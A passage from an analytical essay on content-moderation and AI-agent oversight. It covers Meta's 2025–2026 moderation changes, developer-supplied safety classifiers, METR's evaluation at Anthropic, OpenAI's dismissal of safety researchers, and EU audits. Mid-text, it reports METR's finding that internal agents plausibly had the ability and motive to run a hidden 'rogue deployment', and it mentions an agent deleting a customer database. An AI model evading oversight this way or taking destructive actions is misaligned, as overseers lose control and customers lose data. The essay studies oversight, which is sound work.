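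However, companies can comply with rules about organisation only on paper. Citron and Waldman, in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that the trust and safety profession is surviving recent layoffs by becoming more concerned with legal compliance than with healthy online spaces. Citron has advised technology companies for years, and Waldman has studied them from outside. A company could comply with Douek's proposal by redrawing its organisation chart, so a regulator would also need to check whether the separated team ever gets its way when others in the company disagree.

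### Meta's changes in January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its hate speech rules. It would stop searching for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. It also moved safety teams from California to Texas.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said automated enforcement had produced "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* explains the pullback politically, arguing that Meta gave Trump what he wanted. Trump had written that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would spend the rest of his life in prison if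 he did anything illegal during the 2024 election.

Both motives could have been real. An error rate of 10 to 20 percent is a good reason to demand more certainty before removing a post, but a weaker reason to allow insults that the old rules prohibited, because allowing them changes the aim of the rules rather than how accurately Meta applies them.

Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post. On Facebook, bullying's share of views rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. The share for violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports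 that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts that quarter, its lowest figure since 2018.

These results are less reassuring than they look. A platform that halves its removals without becoming more accurate also halves its mistaken removals, though higher thresholds probably did make Meta more accurate. Prevalence also depends on what the rules prohibit. If 10 in 10,000 views are of hateful posts and the company then permits four of the ten, measured prevalence falls to six in 10,000 even though people see the same posts.

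### Replacing reviewers in 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs across the company that spring, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

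Meta reports that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. But employees who spoke to The Guardian in November said the software missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed harmless posts. One employee kept trying to contact other teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. Some teams had lost half their staff, and others two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

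Both accounts could be accurate because an average can improve while difficult cases get worse. The table uses invented numbers to show how.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward posts | 900 | 90 | 66 |
| Posts that depend on local context | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 96 |

The AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but 50 percent more on posts that need local knowledge. An employee who handles those posts would reasonably conclude that moderation had become worse.

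Losing staff also affects how long mistakes last. If people correct each of their 110 mistakes in two days, users lose a total of 220 days of access to their posts. If nobody has time to correct the AI's 96 mistakes for a week, users lose 672 days. Meta's comparison counts only the number of mistakes, so it would not show this difference.

The two sides may also be describing different software. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case of a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and said they couldn't ask for another review. The New York Times had identified five such accounts, and Meta replied that its older tools had banned all of them. That reply defends the new models, but it doesn't help people who depend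 on a company that still uses the older tools.

Other evidence is mixed. More than 87 percent of Instagram removals were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today, and about 92 percent were correct by mid-2026. Facebook's rate barely changed. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. More people may have heard of the group, so this increase doesn't measure Meta's error rate. But a global average could also hide a real increase in mistakes affecting the activists who contact the group.

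Meta's tests may miss mistakes that its models share with its reviewers. The company trained the models on past human decisions, according to The Decoder, and compares their answers with those of its most experienced reviewers. A model that copied those reviewers' mistakes could therefore still score well. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, asked Meta to publish results for different cultures and conflict zones and to accept independent oversight. Error rates by language and the time Meta takes to correct a mistake would do more to settle the dispute than another overall average.

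### Vykhrest's five lessons

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues that AI companies are repeating mistakes that led to a public backlash against social media in the late 2010s. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, recommends that companies include social and legal experts in safety teams, design safety in from the start, disclose problems, prepare for unintended harm, and involve the people a product may hurt.

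Designing safety in early has the strongest support for agents, since a more limited key would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Vykhrest's claim that adding safety later is "exponentially costlier" is harder to accept without figures, and Railway extended its 48-hour delay after the deletion.

Good evidence also supports preparing before something goes wrong. Facebook's fast queue wasn't ready for the Christchurch report, while the operator of a faulty Wikipedia bot could switch it off quickly.

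The case for wider expertise rests mainly on examples, such as the biologists who caught an agent's faulty calculation. Vykhrest wants companies to include such experts in safety teams rather than only consult them, but doesn't compare the results of the two arrangements.

Disclosure has corrected some mistakes, including the long delays in cross-check, which Meta reduced after a leak. Whether it earns trust is less clear, as Vykhrest also argues. People can read an honest account of a company's failures and reasonably decide to trust the company less.

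Affected groups are good at finding violations that platforms miss, as civil society groups showed when they took cases to Appeals Centre Europe. Vykhrest also wants affected groups to help design products. In their workshops, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded what users wanted from an appeals process, but not whether it would work better. This proposal therefore has the least evidence behind it, although agents make it more important because the person harmed may not be a user.

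### When users or developers supervise agents

An agent's user has the authority that an outsourced reviewer lacks. But the user also wants the task finished, and someone else may suffer if it goes wrong. Most of Anthropic's testers were not attentive, and even an attentive user has limited reason to protect a colleague whose computing job the agent is about to cancel.

A developer that supplies both the agent and its checker has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic sells access to Claude and writes the classifier that can block Claude's actions. Customers notice false alarms and may move to a competitor, while a dangerous action that the classifier misses can go unnoticed or harm someone other than the customer. This gives the developer a commercial reason to prefer a lenient checker.

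The incentive is weaker than the one Meta has with scam ads. A customer whose database disappears is likely to complain or leave, whereas Meta can lose revenue by blocking a scam. Anthropic also published its classifier's 17 percent miss rate, even though the figure was unflattering. But the developer chooses what to measure and publish, and outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

A company could buy its checker from a different developer. That would reduce the conflict of interest, and a different model might catch mistakes that the agent's developer overlooked. But the second developer would see the company's private data and would probably know less about how the agent works. Developers can also ask outsiders to test their safeguards. METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own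 agents.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can see things the public can't if the company gives them access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without anyone knowing.

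METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research can leave less time to test each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. This came to about 27 person-weeks of work on one question at one company. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

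METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 or 3 times. A benchmark measure gave a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer.

Readers can't easily judge which figure is better, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is reasonable, because an account of how one company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether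 METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

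METR has also criticised a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few responses and poorly framed questions. A company can respond to such criticism by improving its next report, but it can also offer less access, which METR has no power to prevent.

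### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who will speak to them openly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

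The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR could share something improperly, and a company could use a confidentiality rule to punish criticism. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Before an investigation starts, OpenAI and METR could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing on what staff may disclose and who decides in doubtful cases.

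### Audits that companies cannot refuse

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, but it must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor finds failings, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about them. The platform can remove confidential material from the public version of the audit report, but regulators receive the complete version.

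The audits have given the public a regular list of failings that platforms must respond to. They show less about whether individual moderation decisions are right, because auditors mainly check whether a platform meets its legal duties. This resembles the compliance work that worries Citron and Waldman.

Article 40 gives researchers a separate right to ask for data that is already public on a platform. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study risks to society. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data. It had also reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made such data too hard to obtain. The Commission has therefore shown that it will enforce the right to public data, but the newer right to internal data is harder to judge so soon.

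Agent oversight has no full equivalent. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't give independent researchers a right to study agents' logs. The table compares a platform audit with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | Platform audit in the EU | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why the outsider gets access | The law requires it | The company agrees |
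| What the outsider receives | A fee | No fee, but free use of models |
| Who can redact the public version | The platform | Anthropic |
| Whether regulators must get the full version | Yes | No equivalent duty |
| Whether the company must respond | Yes, if the auditor finds failings | No equivalent duty |

METR's approach has the advantage of depth. Its staff tested Anthropic's reasoning about a difficult technical question, which a compliance auditor might not have been able to do. A legal right of access would make such work less dependent on the company's goodwill, but it wouldn't by itself provide people skilled enough to do it.

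Researchers couldn't have unrestricted access to agents' logs, because the logs contain customers' code, messages and sometimes passwords. An auditor bound by confidentiality could instead work inside the company, examine a random sample of sessions, and publish only the number examined and the number in which an agent did serious harm.
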